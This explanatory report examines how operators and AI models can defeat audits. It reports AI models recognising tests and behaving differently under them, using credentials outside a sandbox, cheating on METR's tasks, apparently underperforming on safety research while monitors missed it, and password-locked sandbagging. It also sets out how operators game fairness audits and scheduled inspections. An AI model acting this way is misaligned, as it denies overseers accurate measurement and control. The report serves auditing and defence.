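Evidence that a model is dangerous is reliable at every level of access, because an operator has no obvious reason to make its model look more dangerous than it is. If our auditor got the chatbot to write a working attack on a network, the insurer can believe that result even if it distrusts the company. The insurer has to ask why if the chatbot failed to write one, since it may still be able to.

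When an operator is honest and competent, its written attestation can fill many gaps, such as whether customers get the version that was tested. A careless company might sincerely confirm that they do, even though an engineer changed a filter the week before. An AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of catching this because it compares the tested and deployed systems itself. It has a much smaller chance of catching a company that prepared a clean set of logs for the visit.

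An auditor who receives one model's weights for a week could learn a lot about that model and still not know how many others exist, so white-box access alone does not move an audit to a lower row of the table.

An insurer rarely knows which kind of operator it is dealing with. Given the patchy records that Verma and colleagues describe, it would be sensible to assume at least some carelessness and ask for AAL-2 where the possible losses justify the cost. Protection against deception is much more expensive and mostly unavailable. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and arguably every developer racing to release the most capable model has such incentives.

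## Operators that alter what the auditor sees

An operator that knows what an inspector will look at can clean up that part and leave the rest unchanged. Reuters reported in 2025, based on internal company documents, that Meta had done something like this with its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram (Malay Mail, *‘Not findable’*, 2026). Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well Meta dealt with scam ads, and Meta feared they would soon make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue.

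Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rules. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

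The regulators' searches were useful only as a sample of all the ads Meta carried. Once staff had removed the problem ads those searches found, a good result was no longer evidence about ads that used other words. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, offered a reasonable defence, saying that staff removed the ads from the platforms as well as from the library, so people in Japan did see fewer scams. But the documents also describe the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which goes beyond ordinary scam removal.

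Scam ads remained common elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) reports that millions of them generated billions of views in the European Union. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejects the finding and faces a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue if the Commission confirms it. The finding focuses on how Meta assesses and limits the risk of scams, so it does not settle whether the cleaned-up searches misled anyone.

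Volkswagen went further and showed inspectors something false. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the EPA and California's air regulator uncovered the software after independent analysis. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told carmakers it was adding tests designed to find such devices, according to a release reposted as Green Living Guy's *EPA update on recent Volkswagen announcement* (2015).

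Both companies could tell an inspection from ordinary use. AI developers often can too, because the auditor uses its own account on dates set in the contract. Some differences between test and use are accidental. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the ranking algorithm changed without notice. A model may also recognise a test without its operator's help, which needs different remedies.

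### How few answers an operator has to change

Audits of lending and hiring tools often measure a fairness gap like the one in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the demographic parity gap, d, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to 0.05 and tests a lender's model on 400 loan applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The model would approve 60% of the men and 45% of the women, a gap of 0.15, so the lender should fail. Instead of fixing the model, the lender could change some of the answers it sends to the regulator.

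Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changed answers, m, must be at least

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

where ε is the permitted gap and n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by at most 1/n_min, so closing a larger excess takes proportionally more changes. The lender has an excess of 0.10 and would have to change 20 of the 400 answers. If the excess were only 0.01, two would be enough.

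An unbalanced sample makes cheating easier. If the 400 applications came from 360 men and 40 women, approving one more woman would raise the women's approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the lender could pass by changing four answers. The auditor can prevent this by sampling equal numbers from each group.

A larger sample would give the auditor a more precise estimate of the gap but no better protection against false answers. With 4,000 balanced applications, the lender would have to change 200 answers instead of 20, which is still 5% of them.

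### Checking some answers against the real service

An auditor can detect changed answers by including questions whose true answers it already knows, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. For example, the auditor could submit applications through the lender's public website before the audit and include the same applications in the audit. If the lender then approves an applicant its website rejected, the auditor can tell that the lender changed its answer.

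The chance of catching at least one false answer is

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here k is the number of check questions, m is the number of changed answers, n is the number of questions in the audit, and q is the chance that the operator cannot tell a check question from the others. An operator that recognises a check question will answer it truthfully.

If 20 of the 400 questions are checks and the lender can't recognise any of them, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching the lender when it changes two answers, 64% when it changes 20, and 88% when it changes 40. If the lender could recognise half the check questions, the auditor's chance of catching it after 40 changes would fall to 64%.

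Small manipulations are therefore very hard to detect this way. To have a 95% chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions, and would then have little need for the operator's answers. But a lender that changes only two answers is hiding an excess of just 0.01. The auditor is much more likely to catch a lender with a large gap to hide, which is the kind the regulator should care about most.

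The method works only if the auditor can find out how the system treats ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues also suggest crowdsourcing the true answers. If that means asking people what the right answer would be, a mismatch may reflect a model error rather than manipulation by the operator. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so an auditor would have to ask each check question many times, both through its audit account and as an ordinary customer, and compare how often the model refuses or complies.

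The auditor cannot make this comparison for a system that has no ordinary customers. In the cyberattack audit, the auditor tests a version of the model without its filters, and may also want to test the developer's internal coding model. The public service offers neither, so it cannot supply answers to compare against. The auditor needs logs or staff access instead, and the developer controls both.

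### Hiding the audit questions

The lender in the example could choose its 20 false answers because it knew exactly which 400 applications the regulator would count. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol, R²esPIR, that keeps this from the operator:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate questions, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and keeps the answers private. It sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change any of them later without the auditor noticing.
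3. The auditor picks 400 of the questions at random and retrieves those answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and passes or fails the model.

The retrieval step uses private information retrieval, an established technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which one. Roughly, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The operator, which can't decrypt the list, multiplies its table of answers by it and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The protocol is meant to reveal no more of the model's answers than an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters to an operator that regards its model as a trade secret.

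Since the operator does not know which answers count, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. To pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for it to change

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin. A random sample of 400 might show a larger gap than the full 2,000, so a cheat that wants to be confident of passing must bring the gap well below the limit.

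The paper presents this number of changes as the effort the protocol requires of a dishonest operator, but the theorem proves only that making this many is enough to pass. An operator that made fewer might still pass by luck.

Under the protocol, the lender would have to change roughly 100 answers instead of 20 to cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.05 across 2,000 balanced applications. Both figures are 5% of the answers, and the chance of being caught by check questions depends on the share of answers that are false, not their number. The protocol's main benefit is that the lender can no longer be sure of passing, since with the gap exactly at the limit, about half of all random samples would exceed it.

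The lender could go further and remove the gap by changing 150 answers. If approval rates are near one half, it would still fail the audit about a quarter of the time because of sampling error, and 20 check questions that it couldn't recognise would catch it 79% of the time. With such questions, the lender's chance of passing undetected is below 20% however many answers it changes, compared with 36% in an ordinary audit.

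An honest lender with no gap would also fail this audit about a quarter of the time. The regulator could avoid that by testing more applications, but a larger sample also shrinks the margin a dishonest lender needs. Much of the added protection comes from sampling error, so a regulator that wants few false alarms gets less of that protection and needs more check questions to compensate.

### What hidden questions cost and how often they work

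The retrieval itself takes little time or data. Godinot and colleagues measured about 1 millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data per answer for a table of 128 kilobytes, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers. For a table of 8 gigabytes, each answer took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures leave out the set-up and the computation needed to run the model on the candidate questions. That computation is trivial for a credit model but may be prohibitive for an AI agent that works for hours on each hacking exercise, since the lender's audit needed five times as many answers as the regulator would use.

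The paper also estimates detection rates for models trained on three real datasets: credit card clients at risk of default, US defendants scored by COMPAS (a tool that predicts reoffending), and a representative day of posts on Twitter. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit, and the dishonest operator wanted to hide half of its gap. The table shows the chance of catching the operator with 50 check questions.

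| Dataset and groups compared | Gap before cheating | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Twitter posts, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers calculated these figures rather than counting cases of detected cheating. They used the real datasets to work out how many answers an operator would change, then put that number into the detection formula.

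Where the detection rate is low, hiding the questions appears to nearly double it, largely because of how the calculation is set up. In the ordinary audit, the operator removes only half of its gap because that is enough to pass. With hidden questions, the safety margin in the theorem is larger than the permitted gap in every case the paper examines, so the operator in the calculation removes its whole gap, which is the best it can do, and changes about twice the share of answers. A less cautious operator would change fewer answers and be harder to catch, but would fail the audit more often.

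The method is almost useless when the gap is small and affects a small group. On the Twitter figures, fifty check questions would miss the cheat 97% of the time, though a gap of 0.008 may not worry a regulator much.

More fundamentally, the protocol doesn't stop the operator from producing its answers with a more cautious model than customers get. It only stops the operator from changing them after sending the digest. The check questions are the only link between the answers and the live service. The candidate questions must also resemble what real users ask, because an operator that behaves well on 2,000 agreed questions could behave badly on everything else, which was also the problem with Meta's clean-up.

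Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative, in which the operator commits to a model and runs it on encrypted questions it cannot read. The operator and auditor would not need to agree on a candidate set. But computing on encrypted data is slow, and the model often has to be adapted for it. Other ways of proving which model produced an answer rely on zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware.

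### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor can also check the operator's answers against what it already knows about the people they concern. According to Godinot and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and others showed that an auditor with prior knowledge of the correct answers can detect manipulation, provided the operator does not know exactly what the auditor knows. For example, a regulator might hold repayment records for some past borrowers. If a lender approved extra women at random to close its approval gap, it would approve some who had gone on to default, and its decisions would predict repayment less accurately than a commercial lender's should.

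This kind of check needs no encryption or help from the operator, and it also works for a system that the auditor cannot query as a customer. However, an inaccurate model that nobody has manipulated can look like a manipulated one, so the auditor needs to know roughly how accurate the model should be. The auditor also has to keep its records secret, which gets harder each time it uses them to accuse someone.

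Godinot and colleagues point out that hidden questions reduce the need for private records, but the auditor must still prevent the operator from recognising the check questions. The auditor could combine the two methods by drawing the check questions from private records. For dangerous skills, the equivalent would be unpublished hacking exercises that the auditor had already tried on comparable models. If a developer's model did far worse than its general ability suggested, the developer would need to explain why, though the model might have underperformed without the developer's knowledge.

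### Switching models after the audit

An operator could answer every audit question truthfully and then change the model. Yan and Zhang proposed manipulation-proof auditing in 2022 to study this problem. The auditor knows what type of model the operator uses, such as a decision tree, but not the particular model. After the audit, the operator may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the audit questions. The answers must stay the same because the auditor could ask the questions again. The audit is manipulation-proof if every model the operator could switch to has nearly the same gap as the model the auditor tested.

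For simple models, well-chosen questions can achieve this. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, and there are 1,000 possible incomes. The auditor can find the cutoff with ten questions by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. The lender then cannot use any other cutoff without contradicting one of its answers.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that this advantage disappears if the operator's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. No strategy for choosing questions then does better than picking them at random, because the auditor can't learn anything about one applicant from the answer about another. The result also holds for models that can fit any pattern with a limited number of errors.

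Random questions are no worse than carefully chosen ones, but they do not protect the auditor either if the operator switches models after the audit. Suppose a town has 500 men and 500 women, the auditor asks about 200 of each, and the lender approves half of each group. The lender can then adopt a new model that makes the same decisions for those 400 people and treats the other 600 however it likes. The true gap in approval rates between men and women could then be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, even though the auditor measured zero.

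The researchers tested common types of model for tabular data and found that the more flexible types left more room for manipulation. They measured flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a type of model can fit random labels. Their work covers yes-or-no classifiers, but large language models are also very flexible, so an auditor should not expect to rule out manipulation by choosing prompts carefully.

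The theorem describes the worst case, in which the operator builds a new model around the auditor's questions. Few operators would go to that trouble, but operators often change their models for ordinary commercial reasons, and an auditor that only repeats its old questions could miss an unintended deterioration as easily as a deliberate one. The researchers conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access, but an auditor without it can at least ask new questions in each audit.

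### Repeated audits and known dates

Repeated audits create a new opportunity for the operator, which can behave well whenever it expects a visit. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In their simulation, a regulated company reports a figure, such as an error rate, in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of the twice-yearly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from large online platforms.

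In some rounds the simulated auditor compares the reported figure with the true one. It flags the report if the difference is larger than chance would explain, which depends on how many people the report covers:

|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Burnat and Davidson tested five kinds of misreporting against five audit policies, with 30 random runs for each pairing they report. Three policies fixed the audit dates in advance: a single audit, an audit every third round, and four audits on random dates that the company knew. A fourth policy also flagged any report covering fewer than 500 people. The fifth began with two planned audits and examined every later round once an audit found a suspicious difference.

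| What the company does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Always overstates the figure by 0.05 | Every policy catches it at the first audit |
| Reports the best of five estimates | Audits every third round catch it after 2.7 rounds on average |
| Reports figures from two rounds earlier | Audits every third round take 6.4 rounds on average, counting a miss as 12 |
| Overstates by 0.05 and cuts the report from 1,000 people to 100 | Only the minimum sample size catches it |
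| Overstates by 0.05 only when no audit is due | No policy catches it |

The smaller report passes the audit because it is less precise. For a figure near one half, the auditor tolerates a difference of about 0.031 when the report covers 1,000 people and 0.098 when it covers 100. The auditor can detect an overstatement of 0.05 only if the report covers at least 385 people. Auditing every round would not help, since the same imprecise report would pass each time. Requiring a minimum sample size solves this problem but also flags honest companies with few people to report on.

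Keeping the audit dates secret solves the problem in the last row. When Burnat and Davidson hid the four random dates from the company, it could no longer behave well only on those days. The auditor caught a company that overstated its figure in every round after an average of 1.3 rounds, and one that guessed the dates after an average of 2.1. It caught both in all 30 runs. Random dates alone didn't help, because the company that knew them in advance escaped every time. Closer scrutiny after a suspicious result didn't help against that company either, because the planned audits never found anything suspicious.

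More frequent audits also produce more false alarms. At the usual threshold, each audit has about a 5% chance of flagging an honest report, so four audits would flag an honest company at least once about 19% of the time. Burnat and Davidson tested a stricter threshold that kept the false alarm rate across all audits to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then took an average of 4.2 rounds, instead of 2.7, to catch the company that reported the best of five estimates.

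The simulation shows which safeguard suits which kind of misreporting, but not how often companies misreport in these ways. Burnat and Davidson used invented data, and their simulated company does not consider profits, penalties or reputation. It also keeps misreporting in the same way after the auditor catches it. Most importantly, the simulated auditor knows the true figure whenever it audits. A real auditor often has to get that figure from the company's own records, so the detection times are best cases.

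Still, the finding about dates applies fairly directly to AI developers. A developer that offers an outside tester ten days of access before a launch knows when the audit will happen. An embedded evaluator can keep its schedule private if it may read any week's logs without announcing which week. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed periods. OpenAI could prepare for a period agreed in advance, but if the two sides choose a period that has already ended, OpenAI would have to falsify or delete records to change what Apollo sees.

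## AI systems that behave differently when tested

Unannounced dates and hidden questions protect an auditor from an operator that prepares for inspections. They are less effective against a model that reacts to the content of the test, which can happen even when the operator is honest. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that its stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from software tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models can therefore recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

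Evaluation awareness does not harm an audit if the system behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test. cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, calls this property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real.

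Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, hides what a system can do, while behaving more safely under test than in use hides what it tends to do. An auditor checking whether a chatbot could help with a cyberattack should worry about sandbagging. An auditor checking whether a coding agent obeys its restrictions should worry more that the agent behaves better during the test than it does in use.

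### How often models recognise a test

The easiest way to measure test awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in an OpenAI safety test with the same models in comparable real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Infobae reports that, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. The models therefore also mistook some real work for a test.

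Counting how often models remark that they are being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, cites evidence that models without written reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, though their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

Researchers find more signs that a model is aware of being tested when they can see its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 7.6% of the turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests showed clear awareness in the output, the internal activity or both. In roughly six out of seven of those turns, only the internal activity showed it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

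For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Citing the system card, cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed evaluation awareness by this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

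*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple probes on the internal activity of six models with public weights. In every model, a probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Models | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considers that it may be under test | About 29% |
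| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which awareness shapes a choice | 43% |
| Six models in OpenAI's study | Test runs in which the written reasoning mentions an evaluation | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Six models with public weights | How well a probe separates test prompts from deployment prompts | Above 0.7 |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The probe result, for example, shows only that the model represents the two kinds of prompt differently, not that it draws any conclusion from the difference. *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes a model's ability to spot a test when asked from its tendency to consider the possibility unprompted, and measures only the ability.

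Comparisons that use one method on several models are more informative, and Anthropic's recent figures rise from 32% to 43%. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

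### What a model does once it recognises a test

Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025) supports this concern with an experiment that directly changes models' awareness of being evaluated. He reports that removing this awareness makes covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding it makes such behaviour rarer.

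Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results barely changed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case it would do the same in real use, and the original test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

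A much smaller experiment suggests that a new model can react very differently from its predecessor when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a test that tempts models to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

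Telling a model that it is being monitored can have a similar effect. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study of ten mostly older models that had to choose between obeying a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between the monitored and unmonitored conditions. The models faced everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, so the study provides little evidence about agents doing long tasks.

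OpenAI, by contrast, found that all six models it compared did worse in a test than in production. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. An auditor who relied on the test would have thought these models less safe than they were.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they perhaps mistook a genuine warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised their success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it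 substantially.

This may also explain why one added sentence changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much, since that sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. But OpenAI's study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to show how common the pattern is.

An auditor therefore needs to know in which direction, and by how much, awareness of being tested changes a particular model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives neither. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Without an estimate of the effect, a reader cannot use the 43% figure to correct any of the other results.

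### How recognition biases a failure rate

A simple model shows what the correction would require. Let p be the true failure rate in ordinary use, d the chance that the system recognises a test, and e the fraction by which recognition reduces failures. The system fails a share p(1 − e) of the tests it recognises and a share p of the rest, so the auditor observes

d × p(1 − e) + (1 − d) × p = p(1 − de)

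If a system fails 5% of the time in use, recognises 80% of tests and fails 90% less often in those tests, its measured failure rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 1.4%. When a model fails more often because it recognises a test, as in OpenAI's study, the test overstates its failure rate in use.

More tests would not bring the estimate closer to the true failure rate of 5%. With 10,000 tests, the auditor would expect about 140 failures and could report a rate between roughly 1.2% and 1.6% with 95% confidence.

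If the auditor knew d and e, it could divide 1.4% by 0.28 to recover the true rate of 5%. If it knew only that d is 80% and that recognising a test never makes the system more likely to fail, it could still set an upper limit on the true rate. That limit is 1.4% divided by 0.2, or 7%, which would be the true rate if the system never failed a test it recognised. As d approaches 100%, the limit rises until it no longer rules anything out.

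The relevant value of d is the chance that the system recognises a test it would otherwise fail. Those tests may well be the most contrived, because testers build them to provoke misbehaviour. If the system recognised 95% of them, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall to about 0.7%, even if the system recognised far fewer of the harmless tests.

The formula also helps in judging claims of improvement. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. According to Help Net Security, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Better recognition alone could explain the whole fall only if de were at least 0.85, which would require Mythos 5.2 to recognise as tests at least 85% of the scenarios in which it would otherwise have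 misbehaved. That is about twice the 43% in Anthropic's audit transcripts, so some of the improvement is probably real. But most of these scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, which may make them unusually easy to recognise.

The bias can be large enough to defeat a formal standard. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that a system must fail less than 5% of the time. The auditor checks 400 cases and passes the system if 11 or fewer fail. The table shows how often a system that breaks the rule would pass if recognizing the test cut its failures by 60%.

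| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises half | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | Almost never | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | Almost never | Almost never | 12.2% |

### Drawing the sample from real use

Developers try to lower d by making tests more realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI described tests built from failures it had observed in its own agents, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. But models can still recognize simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI argues in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that realism has to keep up with the models, which makes it a continuing expense. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* allows six weeks for the outside review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

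In October 2026 deVadoss proposed using real cases instead. Suppose a developer expects its coding agent to handle 100,000 tasks next month. Before the month begins, the auditor secretly picks 2,000 random numbers between 1 and 100,000 and publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, which hides the numbers but makes any later change detectable. At the end of the month the auditor reveals the numbers, and independent reviewers decide from the records whether the agent failed on the tasks with those numbers.

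When the agent reaches task 48,213, it has no information about whether that number is in the envelope. It must therefore fail on the chosen tasks at the same average rate as on the others, which removes the bias. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor expects about 100 failures among the chosen tasks and will usually report a figure between 4% and 6%. An agent that suspected every task of being a test and behaved well throughout would get a lower figure, but that figure would be accurate because users would receive the same good behaviour.

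The envelope also prevents an auditor who wants to please or embarrass the developer from choosing cases after seeing the results. A regulator or customer can use the sample to grade an evaluator who tested the system before release. If the evaluator predicted a failure rate of 1.4% and the sealed sample shows 5%, they have reason to trust that evaluator's tests less.

Such an audit comes too late to prevent the failures it counts. In the example, about 5,000 tasks would go wrong before the auditor reported. A developer could limit the damage by sampling its own staff's use of a model before release, though staff may ask the model for different things than customers do.

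Reviewing the cases costs money and exposes users' conversations or code to strangers. The reviewers need enough of the record to recognise a failure, which might be one small error in hours of work. The agent must be unable to learn which tasks they will review. The reviewers must also be independent of the developer, because a developer that controls their verdicts can have failures marked as successes. The auditor also needs assurance that the records are complete and that the developer did not leave some tasks out of the count.

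Random sampling is poor at finding rare problems. deVadoss describes a system that fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. With a sample of 400, this system would pass about 85% of the time under the 5% rule. To give that group its own guarantee, the auditor would need a sample of about 31,200. Similarly, if only a few customers in a million ask for help with a cyberattack, a sealed sample of 2,000 tasks will probably contain no such requests. The sample can show how often an agent ignores restrictions in everyday work, but an insurer worried about cyberattacks still needs deliberate tests of what the model can do.

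deVadoss tested the idea only with calculations and simulations on invented data. Nobody has yet shown how well it works with a real language model, or how much the review would cost.

### Tasks the system declines

A system can also openly decline part of a test. Suppose an auditor sets 1,000 tasks, and the system declines 100 and fails 27 of the 900 it attempts. Its failure rate on the attempted tasks is 3%. This is a fair estimate for all 1,000 only if the declined tasks resemble the attempted ones, which is unlikely if the system declines tasks for a reason.

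Treating the declined tasks as missing data is safer. If the system would have handled all of them well, its failure rate is 27 out of 1,000, or 2.7%. If it would have failed them all, the rate is 127 out of 1,000, or 12.7%. The evidence is consistent with any rate in between, before allowing for sampling error. The system exceeds a 5% limit if it would have failed at least 24 of the 100 declined tasks.

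The auditor can narrow the range by getting answers to some of the refused tasks, perhaps by rewording them or using a version of the model that refuses less often. If it gets answers to 50 and finds five failures, the range shrinks to between 3.2% and 8.2%. Answers from another version can be used this way only if both versions would fail the same tasks, which the auditor should check on tasks that both attempt.

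How to count a refusal also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a chatbot will not help with cyberattacks, the auditor can count a refusal as a success, provided the chatbot also refuses its customers. If the claim is about the underlying model's skill, a refusal does not show whether it has that skill. Either way, the report should state the number of declined tasks, since a reader who sees only "3%" cannot work out the range.

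### GPT-5.6 Sol's missing score

Cheating creates a similar problem, because the auditor has an answer but may not know how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

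| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly had it tried, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

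METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was reasonable, but it made the conclusion depend partly on OpenAI's own numbers. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review was for confidential material and did not change any conclusions.

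METR found the overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report this misbehaviour, it would probably notice something more dangerous too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. So a drop in detected cheating could be good or bad news, and METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show which. METR therefore values OpenAI's decision not to train models on how their written reasoning looks, since such training might teach them to conceal their intentions.

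### How well auditors detect sandbagging

An auditor can look for the traces that cheating leaves, but a sandbagging model may just appear weak. OpenAI found a possible example in its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, according to a company report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI presented the tasks as capabilities work, and about 10% when it presented them as safety research.

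In most of the sessions that first alerted OpenAI's researchers, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour. The motive is unclear. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. If so, an auditor would record Astra's refusals as inability, and could not apply the bounds for declined tasks without knowing which tasks it had declined.

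The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, so the organisers could prove that these models had the ability. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them harmless quirks to mislead investigators. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

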